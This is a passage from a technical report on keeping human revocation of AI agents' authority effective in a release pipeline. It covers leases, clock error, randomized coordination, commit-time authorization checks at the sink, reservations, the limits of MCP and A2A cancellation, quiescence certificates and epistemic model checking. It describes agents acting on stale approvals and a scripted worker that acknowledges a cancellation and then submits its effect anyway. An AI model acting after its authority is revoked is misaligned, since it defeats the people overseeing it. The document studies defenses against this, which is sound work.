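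A can work out when it is safe to tell H that the permission has ended, without hearing from P or S. The clocks of P and S are at most two seconds slow and A's is at most two seconds fast, so nobody is still using the lease when A's clock shows four seconds past the expiry time.

If the company also decides that a revocation takes effect only at that point, P knows that its permission is live as long as it holds an unexpired lease. H has given up the power to revoke instantly, as the theorem about losing knowledge requires. But H doesn't have to wait for an answer from P, which might have crashed.

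Some details can ruin this arithmetic:

- **No expiry time.** If the lease just allows "60 seconds" and P starts counting when it arrives, a message that spends three minutes in a queue allows use for about four minutes after issue. P can avoid this by counting from the moment it asked for the lease. A can't have issued the lease before then, so P's clock only has to run at the right speed.
- **A bad clock.** If P's clock is 30 seconds slow, P may use the lease for 92 seconds after issue.
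- **A slow model.** P's model might see ten seconds left on the lease and then take forty to write its tool call. Ordinary software should therefore check the expiry time as the action happens.

Shorter leases make revocation faster, but they need more renewals and are less tolerant of lost connections. The table assumes that P renews each lease halfway through. The last two columns also assume that the clocks agree and that renewals take no time.

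| Lease | Longest use after issue | Renewals per agent per hour | Lost connection that never halts P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 14 seconds | 720 | under 5 seconds |
| 60 seconds | 64 seconds | 120 | under 30 seconds |
| 10 minutes | 604 seconds | 12 | under 5 minutes |

With fifty agents, ten-second leases require 36,000 renewals an hour, compared with 600 for ten-minute leases. If the connection fails for two minutes, an agent with a ten-second lease sits idle for 110 to 115 seconds. An agent with a 60-second lease sits idle for 60 to 90 seconds, and one with a ten-minute lease keeps working. If A goes down for long enough, every agent stops. That is usually acceptable when agents are publishing software, but an agent halfway through moving a customer database also needs a safe way to stop.

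### Acting together with a chance of disagreement

A lease can make agents stop when messages get lost, but it can't make T and P start together. Randomness can make them start together most of the time. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) introduces randomised coordinated attack as the standard problem "but with less coordination". George Varghese and Nancy Lynch devised the random-threshold protocol from the previous section.

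The table shows the outcomes for R = 3 rounds when T and P are both ready to switch. Neither may switch unless both are ready. T picks a threshold of 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, and an agent switches if it has heard the threshold and its level is at least that high.

| Messages lost | Level of T | Level of P | Both switch | Only one switches | Neither switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | 3 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
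| T's last message to P | 3 | 2 | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| both in round 3 | 2 | 2 | 67% | 0% | 33% |
| all in rounds 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 33% | 0% | 67% |
| all from T to P | 1 | 0 | 0% | 33% | 67% |
| all | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

With a longer protocol, the agents disagree less often but are also less likely to act. Suppose the network fails after three perfect rounds. A three-round protocol has already finished, so both agents switch. In a ten-round protocol, both agents are at level 3, so they switch only if the threshold is 3 or less, which has a probability of 30%.

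Varghese and Lynch had proved only that the worst-case chance of disagreement is at least 1/(R + 1). For three rounds, this left a gap between 25% and 33%. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum closed the gap by tracking how fast an agent's chance of switching can grow. Let ε now be the largest chance of disagreement the protocol allows.

With no messages, neither agent may switch, because each must allow for the possibility that the other isn't ready. Suppose that all messages arrive for i rounds and none after that, and that each agent then switches with probability at most iε. If one more message arrives, to T only, P can't tell the difference, so its chance of switching is still at most iε. T's chance can exceed P's by at most ε, because the agents may disagree with probability at most ε, so T's chance is at most (i + 1)ε. If P's message also arrives in that round, T can't tell, so the same limit holds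 for T. By symmetry, it holds for P too. Each full round therefore adds at most ε to each agent's chance of switching. After R full rounds the agents must switch with certainty, so Rε ≥ 1 and ε ≥ 1/R.

The proof uses a rule that forbids the switch unless both agents are ready. With a weaker rule that forbids it only when neither agent is ready, the proof would need one more step at the start and would give only 1/(R + 1). The stricter rule is usually the right one for pipelines.

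The threshold has to stay secret, because an attacker who reads that it is 3 can drop T's last message to P and cause a disagreement every time. The agents should therefore encrypt their messages.

Against ordinary faults, 1/R can be far too pessimistic. If each message has an independent 10% chance of getting lost, O can send P the same instruction four times, and all four copies get lost only once in 10,000 cases. Reaching the same level in the worst case would take 10,000 rounds. But a broken connection loses all four copies together, and the calculation then no longer applies. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum also consider channels on which at least one message gets through in every round. The proven minimum risk there falls to a constant times 3^−R, so each extra round could cut the risk to about a third of its previous value, although they don't give a protocol that achieves this.

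The game theorists Dov Monderer and Dov Samet developed a related idea, common p-belief, in 1989. An agent p-believes a fact if the fact has probability at least p given the agent's local state. The fact is common p-belief if everyone p-believes it, everyone p-believes that everyone p-believes it, and so on without end.

Unlike common knowledge, common p-belief can come from one unreliable message. Suppose T sends P an instruction that has a 90% chance of arriving, and it arrives. P is certain that it has arrived, and T is 90% sure. So whenever the instruction arrives, both agents believe with at least 90% probability that it has, and the same reasoning covers every further level. If both agents act on these beliefs and switch, T will switch alone one time in ten. Gonczarowski and Moses note that when the harm from a failed attack is finite, their generals need a version of common p-belief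 that is tied to events in the same way as their common knowledge. The harm from a failure is also finite for most decisions in a pipeline, so common p-belief suits them, provided that somebody has measured how often messages get lost.

### Choosing a guarantee

| Requirement | Assumption needed | Guarantee obtained | Failure if the assumption breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents switch close together | each message reaches everyone within a window of ε seconds | they switch within ε seconds of each other | one agent works alone on the new build |
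| Agents switch at a set time | the message arrives before then, and clocks differ by at most ε | they switch within ε seconds of each other | an agent switches at the wrong time or not at all |
| All agents switch eventually | every message eventually arrives | each agent switches, with no deadline | some agents stay on the old build |
| T acts after P, without a reply from P | a limit on delivery time, and P obeys at once | the right order of events | T starts while P is still working |
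| Silence means "not revoked" | a delivery limit, no lost messages, and at most f crashes among f + 1 reporters | P knows that there was no earlier revocation to report | P publishes without an approval |
| Permission ends without a message | clocks within 2 seconds of true time, and a check at the moment of action | a 60-second lease ends within 64 seconds of issue | use continues for longer, by the amount of the clock error |
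| Agents act together although messages get lost | R rounds, and losses that don't depend on the threshold | at most a 1/R chance that only one acts | an attacker can force a disagreement |
| Agents act on probable agreement | known odds of losing a message | common p-belief, with a known risk of acting alone | one agent acts alone more often than planned |

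## Checking authority where the action takes effect

A lease would have stopped build 7 only if S had checked it at the moment of deployment. Designers face the same choice with every revocable permission. They can try to tell every agent about each revocation in time, or they can have the sink refuse any action that is no longer authorised, whatever the agents have heard.

### Only the sink has to know

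| | Inform every agent | Have S check |
|---|---|---|
| Who must know of the revocation | O, P and every other agent that can call S | S |
| By when | while the agent can still stop the job | 10:30, when S deploys |
| What O must know to report "stopped" | that those agents know, and that S has no job left in its queue | that A recorded the revocation before any deployment |
| If a summary omits the revocation | P may publish | S refuses |
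| If the company adds an agent | the new agent needs the news too | nothing changes, if it can act only through S |

With the check at S, safety depends on one formula, □(deploy_S → K_S live). P may publish based on an old note, because S will refuse a build that H has withdrawn. P should still learn of the revocation eventually, but a delay now wastes effort rather than endangering customers.

No agent can know that an approval is live while news of a revocation may be in transit, so S can satisfy the formula only from a special position. Suppose A's entries and S's deployment records are in the same database. S locks the entry for build 7, reads it, records the deployment and releases the lock. The entry can't change between the read and the write, so S knows that the approval is live as it deploys. This is consistent with Chandy and Misra's theorem about losing knowledge, because H can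 no longer make a revocation take effect immediately. A revocation takes effect when the database records it, and it may have to wait a few milliseconds for the lock. On the morning of build 7, S would have found the revocation from 10:24 and refused to deploy.

The check protects only what passes through S. If T has its own credential for the servers, or U can upload the build to a mirror site, either can bypass even a perfect check at S. S also can't take back information. If P emailed the release notes to customers at 10:22, refusing the build at 10:30 doesn't unsend them. Santos-Grueiro excludes disclosed information from the guarantee for this reason, so the company would have to treat the email service as another sink with its own check.

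The agents may also waste a lot of work. Between 10:24 and 10:30 they can go on preparing a release that S is going to refuse, so it is still worth sending them the news. (Santos-Grueiro also tested how models respond to such notices, which a later section covers.)

Checking one action at a time can also miss a forbidden combination. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*, give the example of an agent diagnosing a failed deployment. The agent is allowed to select an unreviewed build and to send customer traffic to the selected build, but not to do both without a review in between. A sink with no memory receives the same traffic request whether or not the review took place, so it must either allow the request in both cases or block it in both. The sink's local state therefore has to include the relevant history. Zhu and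 Wang's mechanism also checks each change of plan against the original task. In tests on small formal models of such tasks, it kept all 48 harmful plans out of forbidden states and let all 48 harmless counterparts finish.

### One complete justification

An entry marked "live" is not enough to show that S may deploy, because the entry might belong to a different build or the tests might not have finished. Santos-Grueiro's commit-time authorization lists five kinds of evidence that a sink may need at the moment it commits an effect (makes it durable).

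| Evidence | What it establishes | Example for build 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | a live approval covers this exact effect | H's approval, as recorded in A |
| Premise | the facts behind the approval still hold | the list of target customers has not changed |
| Dependency | everything that had to happen first has happened | T has finished its tests |
| Binding | the request matches what was approved | the files are those of build 7, and the target is the customer service |
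| Eligibility | this route to the effect is still open | O has not cancelled P's part of the job |

Every policy must require a grant and a binding, but can leave out the other three where they don't apply. The evidence comes as signed claims from whoever is responsible for each fact, such as the approval service or the orchestrator. An agent may carry a reference to a justification, but it cannot write or alter the claims, so the words "H has approved" in P's context do not count as evidence.

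All the claims must also belong to one justification. Let J stand for a justification and s for a kind of evidence that the policy requires. The rule is

**there is a J such that, for every s, J's claim of kind s is valid.**

A programmer could easily write a weaker check that looks almost the same:

**for every s, there is a J whose claim of kind s is valid.**

Santos-Grueiro shows the difference with a support ticket. Somebody gives approval 3 when the ticket is at version 7. The ticket then changes to version 8, and somebody gives approval 4 for that version. Somebody later revokes approval 4 but not approval 3.

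| | Grant | Premise |
|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | live | the ticket is at version 7, which is out of date |
| Approval 4 | revoked | the ticket is at version 8, which is current |

The weaker check combines the live grant from approval 3 with the current premise from approval 4 and allows the change. Both claims are authentic and current, but no live approval covers a change to version 8. The sink has verified that some approval is live and that some approval was for version 8, but not that the same approval meets both conditions.

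The remedy is to put the identifier of one justification in every claim and reject any mixture. When Santos-Grueiro removed this test from the checking program, the program accepted the mixed justification. All the examples of such mixing are constructed, so there is no evidence of how often it happens in deployed systems.

Grants can be too vague as well. In an early version of the experiments, a grant named only a numbered period of approval, and even the protected sinks accepted a grant meant for another effect. Writing the whole effect into the grant took 30 lines of code and stopped all six such cases.

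One complete justification is enough, even if others have lapsed. If two managers have each approved the release and one withdraws approval, S can still deploy on the other's. Likewise, in VERA, an agent keeps its authority as long as one path to the root remains. A company that wants to require both approvals has to list the second as a further kind of required evidence.

### Checking and acting in one step

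Santos-Grueiro's monitor, CommitGate, gathers the claims and looks for a complete justification before the request reaches the sink. H can revoke the authority after this check, so the sink validates it again in the same atomic step as the write. It can do this with a lock or with a conditional write that fails if the relevant entries have changed.

Santos-Grueiro compared several arrangements on 24 scripted cases, half of which the policy forbade. A service with no checks applied all 12 forbidden effects. Rechecking the resource just before the write still allowed 9 of them, including every case in which the authority disappeared after the check. When the sink made the full check as part of the write, it applied none of the forbidden effects and all 12 permitted ones. The sink did equally well without CommitGate, so the safety came from the check inside the sink. CommitGate mainly adds shared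 code, early refusals and an explanation of which evidence was missing.

Some failures happen when no model has a chance to prevent them. LangChain, a framework for building agents, can pause before a tool call until a person approves it, but it doesn't reread the facts before carrying out the call. Santos-Grueiro changed the facts during this pause in 23 runs. LangChain applied all 28 pending writes without authority, and no model had a turn between the change and the write. The same writes failed when the protective check was in place.

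In another case, with no outside intervention, five models each put two writes into one message, both approved for version 7 of a ticket. The first write moved the ticket to version 8, so the approval for the second was out of date. LangChain always applied the second write, and the protected version always refused it. Whether that refusal is desirable depends on the policy. The policy here tied each approval to the whole ticket, so the protected version also refused some writes because somebody had changed a field the agent had never read. A designer can avoid such refusals by tying each approval only to the facts that matter to it, but the check becomes unsafe if the designer omits one of those facts.

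### Reservations between services

S can lock its own records, but it can't usually lock an approval database that another organisation runs. By the time S receives A's answer, H may have revoked. Santos-Grueiro handles this with a reservation, a short-lived grant that works once:

1. A checks the complete justification and issues a reservation that names the exact effect, the version of the resource, an expiry time and a number that A never uses again.
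2. S verifies the reservation and the current version of the resource.
3. S applies the effect and records the number as used, in one indivisible step. It refuses any later request with the same number.

As with a lease, clock errors extend the time limit. If a reservation lasts τ seconds and both clocks stay within ε seconds of a common time, S can use it at most τ + 2ε seconds after A issued it. A revocation during that time does not cancel the reservation. The reservation also reflects dependencies and eligibility only as they stood when A issued it.

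The timing of the reservation request matters. If P had obtained a fifteen-minute reservation with its call at 10:20, S could still have used it at 10:30, six minutes after H's revocation. If S instead requests a one-second reservation at 10:30, A has already received the revocation and refuses.

Very short reservations can expire before anyone uses them. In one test, sixteen workers shared a single client program, and the median delay between issue and use was 342 milliseconds, so almost no attempts finished within the 100-millisecond limit. When each worker had its own process, the delay fell to about 21 milliseconds and more than 95% of attempts succeeded. When all sixteen tried to change the same record, only one could succeed, however long the reservations lasted, because its write changed the version that the other fifteen reservations named. CommitGate added less than a millisecond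 on average to a process that took roughly 50 milliseconds.

### What the Lean proofs assume

Santos-Grueiro proved these guarantees in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The main theorem covers sequences of events in which people revoke approvals, resources change and agents submit requests in any order. Every effect that the sink commits has a complete, valid justification at the moment of the commit. The result depends on several assumptions:

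- Every protected effect passes through the sink, and the check and the write form one indivisible step.
- The policy lists every fact on which authorisation depends, and trusts the right service for each.
- Those services sign only true claims and never give two justifications the same identifier, and nobody can forge their signatures.
- For reservations, the clocks stay within the stated bound.

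The Lean files also contain 20 counterexamples that show the limits of particular checks and assumptions. For example, if a service reuses an identifier, a mixture of two approvals can pass as a single justification. If the policy omits a relevant fact, even an atomic sink can commit a forbidden effect.

In epistemic logic, the assumptions determine which runs are in R. S knows that the approval is live because R contains no run in which A signs a false claim. If R included a run in which A signed such a claim and H never approved the build, S would have the same local state in it, and so would no longer know that the approval is live.

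The proofs do not cover crash recovery, policy changes or how long S must keep the used numbers, and they do not show that the Python programs behave like the mathematical model. The strongest theorem ties each approval to the version it was given for, but it relies on the assumption about honest claims. Neither of the prototypes that split approvals and resources between two services meets that assumption, so the theorem does not apply to them as built.

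### Cancelling is a request

A sink that checks authority can stop build 7 without anyone's cooperation. H may still want to stop the agents themselves, and the usual way is to cancel their tasks. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. In its July 28, 2026 version, a program can cancel a request by closing the connection that carries the answer or, on a local connection, by sending a notice with the request's number (Model Context Protocol, *Cancellation*, 2026). The server should then stop work on the request, free its resources and send no response. It may ignore the cancellation if it doesn't recognise the request, has already finished or cannot cancel that kind of work.

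The server does not acknowledge the cancellation. Suppose P has cancelled a request under these rules and hears nothing more. P's local state is then the same in at least three runs:

- The server stopped in time.
- The server finished the work before the cancellation arrived.
- The server could not cancel the work and is still doing it.

P therefore doesn't know whether the work has stopped. The specification recommends that P ignore any late response, even though that response would be the only evidence that the work went ahead. A designer who cares about the outcome should have ordinary software record late responses, even if it doesn't pass them to the model.

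Longer jobs can use MCP's tasks, which the Agentic AI Foundation reports were moved into a separate extension in the July revision. The server returns a reference to the task, and the client periodically checks its status. The server answers a cancellation request with an empty acknowledgement. The Model Context Protocol documentation describes cancellation as "cooperative", and a task may still end in another state, such as completed. The client can keep checking until the status shows how the task ended, but that status doesn't cover any job the task may have put in someone else's queue.

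Agent2Agent (A2A), a standard for communication between agents from different builders, has a cancel operation that returns a description of the task. According to Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1*, if the agent supports the operation, the caller should expect no more updates about the task. The caller therefore can't tell from later silence whether the task left something running.

These rules are reasonable, because no protocol can guarantee that work a remote service has already completed will be undone, and P's own cancellation of build 7 arrived a minute late. But a successful cancellation is not evidence that nothing more will happen. Zhu and Wang note that measurements of the stop controls in current agent frameworks have also found that they do less than their names imply.

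### A certificate that the work has stopped

Zhu and Wang's root-scoped quiescence protocol is meant to establish that authority from one source, such as H's approval, can produce no new effects. A cancellation can't establish this quiescence. Work under anyone else's authority may continue. Suppose H's authority for the release carries the number 1, which Zhu and Wang call its epoch.

1. **The cut.** At 10:24 a permanent ledger retires epoch 1. From then on, nobody can issue or delegate new authority under it. The same step fixes a list of every service, sink and channel that work under epoch 1 could reach, and of every message already sent under it.
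2. **The fences.** Each sink learns of the cut and installs a fence, a permanent rule that rejects any further action under epoch 1. It signs a receipt for each relevant action that it accepted before the fence.
3. **The reports.** Each service lists the work it still holds under epoch 1, accounts for it and signs the result.
4. **The messages.** A coordinator matches every message sent under epoch 1 with exactly one outcome. Either a listed service accepted it, a fence rejected it or it expired.

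The ledger and the sinks are separate systems, so the cut alone does not stop anything already under way. Messages need their own step because one can leave the first service before that service reports and reach the second after the second has reported. Both services can then correctly report that they hold no work, and the message appears in neither report. Matching messages by identity, rather than just counting them, also prevents a lost message and a duplicate from cancelling out.

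This evidence determines whether H receives the verdict "quiescent", "not quiescent" or "indeterminate". If it shows that some work remains, the verdict is "not quiescent", even if other evidence is missing.

H has to read a verdict of "quiescent" carefully, because an action counts as accepted once it can proceed without another authorisation check, which may be well before customers notice anything.

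| S's last check of authority | S installs its fence | Build 7 at 10:30 | Verdict, if all other evidence is complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:30, as it deploys | 10:29 | S refuses it | quiescent |
| 10:30, as it deploys | 10:32 | goes live | quiescent after 10:32, with a receipt for the deployment |
| 10:20, as it queues the job | 10:29 | goes live | quiescent, with a receipt for the queued job |
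| S offers no fence and no list of its jobs | never | goes live | indeterminate |

If S made its last check at 10:20, H could receive a certificate of quiescence at 10:29 and see build 7 go live a minute later. The certificate would still be correct, because deploying build 7 was not a new decision. H can know that build 7 cannot go live only if H also looks at the receipts or S checks authority as it deploys.

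The certificate is best understood as a claim about knowledge:

**K_coordinator(no listed sink will accept another action under epoch 1).**

The definition of knowledge also explains why an uncooperative service leaves the verdict at "indeterminate". Two histories can give the coordinator the same observations even though a late effect is still possible in only one of them, so the coordinator can't know that the work has stopped, however long it waits. A service that stays unreachable can therefore block the certificate forever.

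Because the fences are permanent, the certified fact is stable. H can read the certificate an hour later and still rely on it, whereas a message that an approval is live could be out of date by then. H's knowledge depends on the list being complete. If the company forgot to list a mirror site, the model contains no run in which the build reaches customers through that site, and the certificate doesn't cover it.

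Zhu and Wang tested the protocol on 17 scripted cases. In the central comparison, a worker process scheduled an effect, acknowledged a cancellation and then submitted the effect anyway. The sink accepted the effect in the two cases with only a cancellation and in the one case with a cut but no fence. It rejected the effect in the two cases with a cut and a fence, and in two more that involved a restart and a process with outdated information. The comparison shows that the fence is the part that stops late effects.

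All 17 cases ended as expected, and a separately written checker agreed. The checker also rejected all 44 records that the researchers had altered, even though they had recomputed the digital fingerprints to match. The tests show that the program follows its own rules. But everything ran locally with simulated endpoints, so they don't show whether real MCP or A2A services can supply the evidence the program needs.

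### Guards that test knowledge

The sinks so far look for particular evidence. A guard can also test directly whether the available information settles what to do. Shan and colleagues' gate, which three agents feed by filling in forms about a security advisory, works this way. Let C(s) be the set of all complete records that fit a partly unresolved record s, and let π be the policy that assigns an action to each complete record. The gate acts only if

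**{π(c) : c ∈ C(s)} contains exactly one action.**

The gate treats the completions as the cases it cannot tell apart, so it acts when it knows which action the policy prescribes, even if it doesn't know all the facts. Suppose a release policy rejects every build that fails its tests. If build 7 has failed, the gate can reject it without knowing whether H's approval is live. If the build has passed, the decision depends on the approval, so the gate has to wait. For this to work, the software must mark an old approval as "unknown" rather than leave it as "live".

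How the three forms are combined into one record matters a lot. Shan and colleagues replayed their 36 recorded cases under five rules for combining them, including majority voting and marking disagreements, the two already compared.

| Rule for combining the forms | Acted when it should have held back (of 12) | Acted when action was due (of 24) | Right overall (of 36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use one chosen agent's form | 3 | 19 | 27 |
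| Take a majority vote on each field | 1 | 20 | 30 |
| Mark every disagreement as unresolved | 0 | 17 | 29 |
| Use the last form to arrive | 2–4 | 19–22 | 27–29 |
| Let one definite value override "unknown" | 6 | 21 | 26 |

The choice between majority voting and marking disagreements depends on how much worse a wrong action is than a delay. When the pipeline used the last form to arrive, 7 of the 12 cases went wrong in at least one of the six orders of arrival, but none went wrong in all six, so safety in those 7 cases depended on which model happened to answer last.

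Shan and colleagues also prove that if one rule always leaves at least as many possibilities open as another, it can never authorise an action that the other would not. For the same reason, adding runs to R can destroy knowledge of a basic fact but not create it.

The test was small, and the researchers used the gate's own policy to decide which cases called for restraint. The gate also gives no protection when all three agents make the same mistake, because then the true record is not among the completions.

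In EPLA (Epistemic Probabilistic Language Agents), a design by Nasiri and colleagues, a symbolic guard checks knowledge conditions against its exact record of the system, never against the model's summary. If the guard refuses an action, it returns the condition that failed. A person who disagrees can authorise a new action or change a rule, but cannot declare the failed condition true. The guard's check and the update of the record must also use the same version of the state, a requirement that corresponds to Santos-Grueiro's atomic check.

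In EPLA's mathematics, an agent knows a fact if it assigns the fact probability one. Nasiri and colleagues prove that changing the probabilities of the possible histories never changes the guard's decision, as long as none falls to zero. P therefore can't know that the approval is live just because a delayed revocation is extremely unlikely.

They also prove that a computer can always decide conditions in which no K applies to another. "P knows that H has revoked" has this form, but "O knows that P knows that H has revoked" does not, so the result doesn't cover O's report.

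A larger gap is that the proofs cover only calls in which two agents exchange everything they know at once. EPLA allows for one-way messages but does not yet give them a formal meaning, so the proven part cannot represent a revocation that H has sent and P has not read. Nasiri and colleagues have not built the system, so its guard is also untested with real agents.

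## Verifying a design with an epistemic model checker

An ordinary model checker explores a finite model to answer questions about time, such as whether a build can go live before its tests finish. An epistemic model checker also answers questions about knowledge, such as whether O will know that P has read a revocation. Unlike EPLA's proofs, it can handle a message that is still in transit.

### Six states and one lossy channel

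The method is easiest to follow on a model small enough to check by hand. Suppose build 7 is waiting to go to a second group of customers. H makes one final decision to keep or revoke the approval. Every minute, O sends P the decision, as "go" or "stop", over a channel that may lose any message. P publishes when it reads "go". If H has revoked the approval, O reports "stopped" to H as soon as it has sent P the first message.

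Three variables describe this system: `revoked`, `sent` (whether O has sent anything yet) and `heard` (what P has read). They have twelve combinations, but the system can reach only six.

| State | H's decision | Has O sent it? | What P has read | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | keep | no | nothing | 3, 4 |
| 2 | revoke | no | nothing | 5, 6 |
| 3 | keep | yes | nothing | 3, 4 |
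| 4 | keep | yes | "go" | 4 |
| 5 | revoke | yes | nothing | 5, 6 |
| 6 | revoke | yes | "stop" | 6 |

A checker finds these states by starting from 1 and 2 and adding every state that one more step can lead to, until a further step adds nothing new. MCK, the checker from the University of New South Wales (UNSW), lets a designer describe the lossy channel as a choice between two branches that are always open. The notation here follows UNSW's *MCK 1.1.0 User Manual* (2014):

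```
if True -> heard := Stop
[] True -> skip
fi
```

In the first branch the message arrives, and in the second nothing happens. The checker follows both.

Next, the checker groups the states that look the same to each agent. O sees H's decision and whether that decision has been sent, so its groups are {1}, {2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6}. P sees only what it has read, so its groups are {1, 2, 3, 5}, {4} and {6}.

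An agent knows a fact in a state if the fact is true throughout the agent's group for that state. H has revoked in states 2, 5 and 6, and P's only group that lies entirely within that set is {6}, so P knows of the revocation only in state 6. To find out where O knows that P knows, the checker repeats the test with {6} as the set. None of O's groups lies entirely within {6}, so O never knows that P knows of the revocation.

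### Three requirements and a repair

Three of the four requirements for the release pipeline look like this in MCK's notation:

```
-- P publishes only if P knows that the approval is live
spec_obs = AG (heard == Go => Knows P (neg revoked))

-- After a revocation, P eventually knows of it
spec_obs = AG (revoked => AF (Knows P revoked))

-- O reports "stopped" only if O knows that P knows
spec_obs = AG ((sent /\ revoked) => Knows O (Knows P revoked))
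```

`AG` means "in every reachable state", `AF` means "eventually on every run", and `neg` means "not". The prefix `spec_obs` selects the view in which agents use only their current observations. This view is enough here because the variables keep their values, so neither agent forgets anything relevant.

The first formula holds because P publishes only in state 4, which is in a group of its own, and H has kept the approval there.

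The second formula fails because of the run 2, 5, 5, 5 and so on, in which the channel loses every message. A designer can again assume that the channel won't lose every message by adding the line `fairness = heard /= Nothing`. The checker then ignores runs in which P never reads anything. Every remaining run from state 2 reaches state 6, so the formula holds.

The third formula fails even with this assumption. A run of one step refutes it:

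| Minute | State | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | H has revoked, and O has sent nothing |
| 1 | 5 | O has sent "stop", the channel has lost it, and O reports "stopped" |

P has read nothing, so it can't rule out that H kept the approval. The formula also fails in state 6, where P has read "stop". O's report happens to be right in that state, but O can't distinguish it from state 5. A tester who tried the pipeline only on a good network would see a correct report every time.

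To repair the protocol, P can answer "stop" with a receipt every minute, over the same unreliable channel, and O can wait for a receipt before it reports. This adds one state:

| State | H's decision | Has O sent it? | What P has read | Does O have a receipt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | revoke | yes | "stop" | yes |

State 6 can now lead to 6 or 7. P can't tell these two apart, so its last group becomes {6, 7}, and it knows of the revocation in both. O can tell state 7 from every other state, so {7} is a group of its own, and it lies within {6, 7}. O therefore knows in state 7 that P knows, and the new requirement holds:

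```
spec_obs = AG (receipt => Knows O (Knows P revoked))
```

The first two formulas give the same results as before. An O that never reported anything would also pass, so it is worth also checking `AG (revoked => EF receipt)`, which states that after a revocation some run still leads to a receipt. This formula holds. To show that O always succeeds in reporting eventually, the designer would also have to assume that the channel can't lose every receipt.

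The first formula holds only because H can't revoke a "go". If H can revoke it at any time, the model gains a state in which H has revoked it but the last thing P read was "go". P can't distinguish this state from state 4, so the formula fails and the check has to move to S.

### Common knowledge as a fixed point

A checker needs only finitely many steps to compute common knowledge. It starts with the set Z of all states and repeatedly replaces Z with

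**the states where E(revoked ∧ Z) holds,**

until Z stops changing. The result is the largest set that the replacement leaves as it is, which logicians call the greatest fixed point. In the repaired model the sets shrink quickly:

| Pass | States left in Z | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| start | 1 to 7 | |
| 1 | 6, 7 | both agents know that H has revoked |
| 2 | 7 | both know that both know |
| 3 | none | |

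The revocation is never common knowledge between O and P, even after O has a receipt. As in the generals' problem, a chain leads from state 7 through states 6 and 5 to state 3, where H never revoked, and at each step either O or P cannot tell the current state from the next.

### Sets too large to list

Seven states fit in a table, but twenty yes-or-no variables have more than a million combinations, so checkers usually store a set of states as a binary decision diagram. Huang and van der Meyden illustrate this with three variables a, b and c and the set of states where exactly one of a and b is true. A full decision tree tests a, then b, then c, and has seven branching points and eight leaves. Since c doesn't affect whether a state is in the set, the tests of c can be removed. Merging the identical parts then leaves three branching points and two leaves.

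The saving depends on the order of the questions. Finding the best order is NP-hard, so no known method is efficient in every case, but rules of thumb often do well.

The checker can combine these diagrams directly, without listing the states in them. If R is the set of reachable states and an agent i uses only its current observation, then K_i φ corresponds to

**for all values of the variables that i cannot see, R → φ.**

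In the repaired model, the variables hidden from P are `revoked`, `sent` and `receipt`. When `heard` is `Stop`, `revoked` is true in every reachable combination of these three, so P knows of the revocation. One operation on the diagrams checks this for all of P's groups at once.

### Choosing a checker

MCK and MCMAS work with runs and local states. SMCDEL is based on dynamic epistemic logic, which starts from a set of possible situations and describes how events such as announcements change what agents know.

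| | MCK | MCMAS | SMCDEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | a program for the environment and one for each agent | ISPL, a modular language built around agents | variables, a law that limits their values, and the variables each agent sees |
| Views | current observation, observation plus clock, and both kinds of perfect recall | current observation | no setting, since each update changes what agents know |
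| Operators | K, C, linear and branching time, fixed points | K, C, D, branching time, and what groups can bring about | K, C and public announcements |
| Counterexamples | a run or an interactive game, for some algorithms | counterexamples and example runs | a list of the states where a formula holds |
| Latest public version | 1.1.0, plus a development version from 2025 | 1.3.0 | 1.3.0, from April 2024 |

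MCK suits pipelines best because it supports agents that remember, but its public version is old. The manual dates from August 2014, and UNSW's *MCK* web page, where anyone can try the tool, still runs version 1.1.0. In November 2025, van der Meyden announced a new version, mck2, on a university course page (Hunter and Van der Meyden, 2025). It lets agents take turns, so designers can model agents that don't act in lock-step. Van der Meyden describes it as a work in progress and says some features, including probability, are disabled or don't yet work correctly.

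The kind of counterexample depends on the algorithm. For small models, MCK can list every state and let the user play a game against it. If a formula fails, MCK has a winning strategy, and playing the game leads the user to the states that refute the formula. MCK can also search for counterexamples up to a chosen length. This can reveal faults, but finding none doesn't prove that longer runs are safe.

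Imperial College London distributes MCMAS as open-source software. Its graphical interface requires Java 7, a version from 2011, so users may prefer the command line. Designers can partly work around the restriction to current observations by storing what an agent should remember in variables it can see, as the seven-state model does.

Gattinger's *SMCDEL* uses the puzzle of the children with muddy foreheads as an example. Somebody announces that at least one of three children is muddy, and all three then say twice that they don't know whether they are muddy. SMCDEL confirms that it is now common knowledge that all three are muddy. This works because everyone hears each announcement at once, which O and P can't rely on. The ready-made program handles only public announcements, so a designer who wants to model a lossy channel has to use SMCDEL as a Haskell library. The *smcdel* page on Hackage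 (2024) lists the current release.

### From a knowledge test to a test an agent can run

O's rule could be "report 'stopped' if you know that P knows of the revocation". This is a knowledge-based program, which O can't run directly. A programmer has to replace the knowledge test with a concrete test of O's local state, such as whether a receipt has arrived. The resulting program implements the original if the two tests agree whenever O applies the rule.

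This definition is circular. What O knows depends on the possible runs, which depend on what the agents do, which in turn depends on what they know. As a result, a knowledge-based program may have no implementation, one or several. Two artificial rules show how. Suppose P has the same local state at 11:00 in every run:

| Rule for P at 11:00 | If P's program always publishes | If it never publishes | Implementations |
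|---|---|---|---|
| Publish if you know that you won't | P doesn't know this, so it shouldn't publish | P knows this, so it should publish | none |
| Publish if you know that you will | P knows this, so it should publish | P doesn't know this, so it shouldn't publish | two |

Both rules test what P knows about the future. Huang and van der Meyden avoid the problem by allowing only tests about the present and requiring that agents always know the time. An implementation then always exists, and all implementations behave the same way. The starting states determine what the agents know at time 0, that knowledge determines their first actions, those actions determine the possible states at time 1, and so on.

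MCK can work out the implementation in the same order. The programmer puts a placeholder where the test belongs and states the knowledge formula it must match. At each time step, MCK computes the reachable states, groups them by what the agent sees, evaluates the formula for each group, and writes a condition that picks out the groups where the formula is true. For O's rule in the repaired model, this gives "never" at minutes 0 and 1, and `receipt` from minute 2 on. The method requires programs that finish, so the designer would have to limit how many minutes O and P keep trying.

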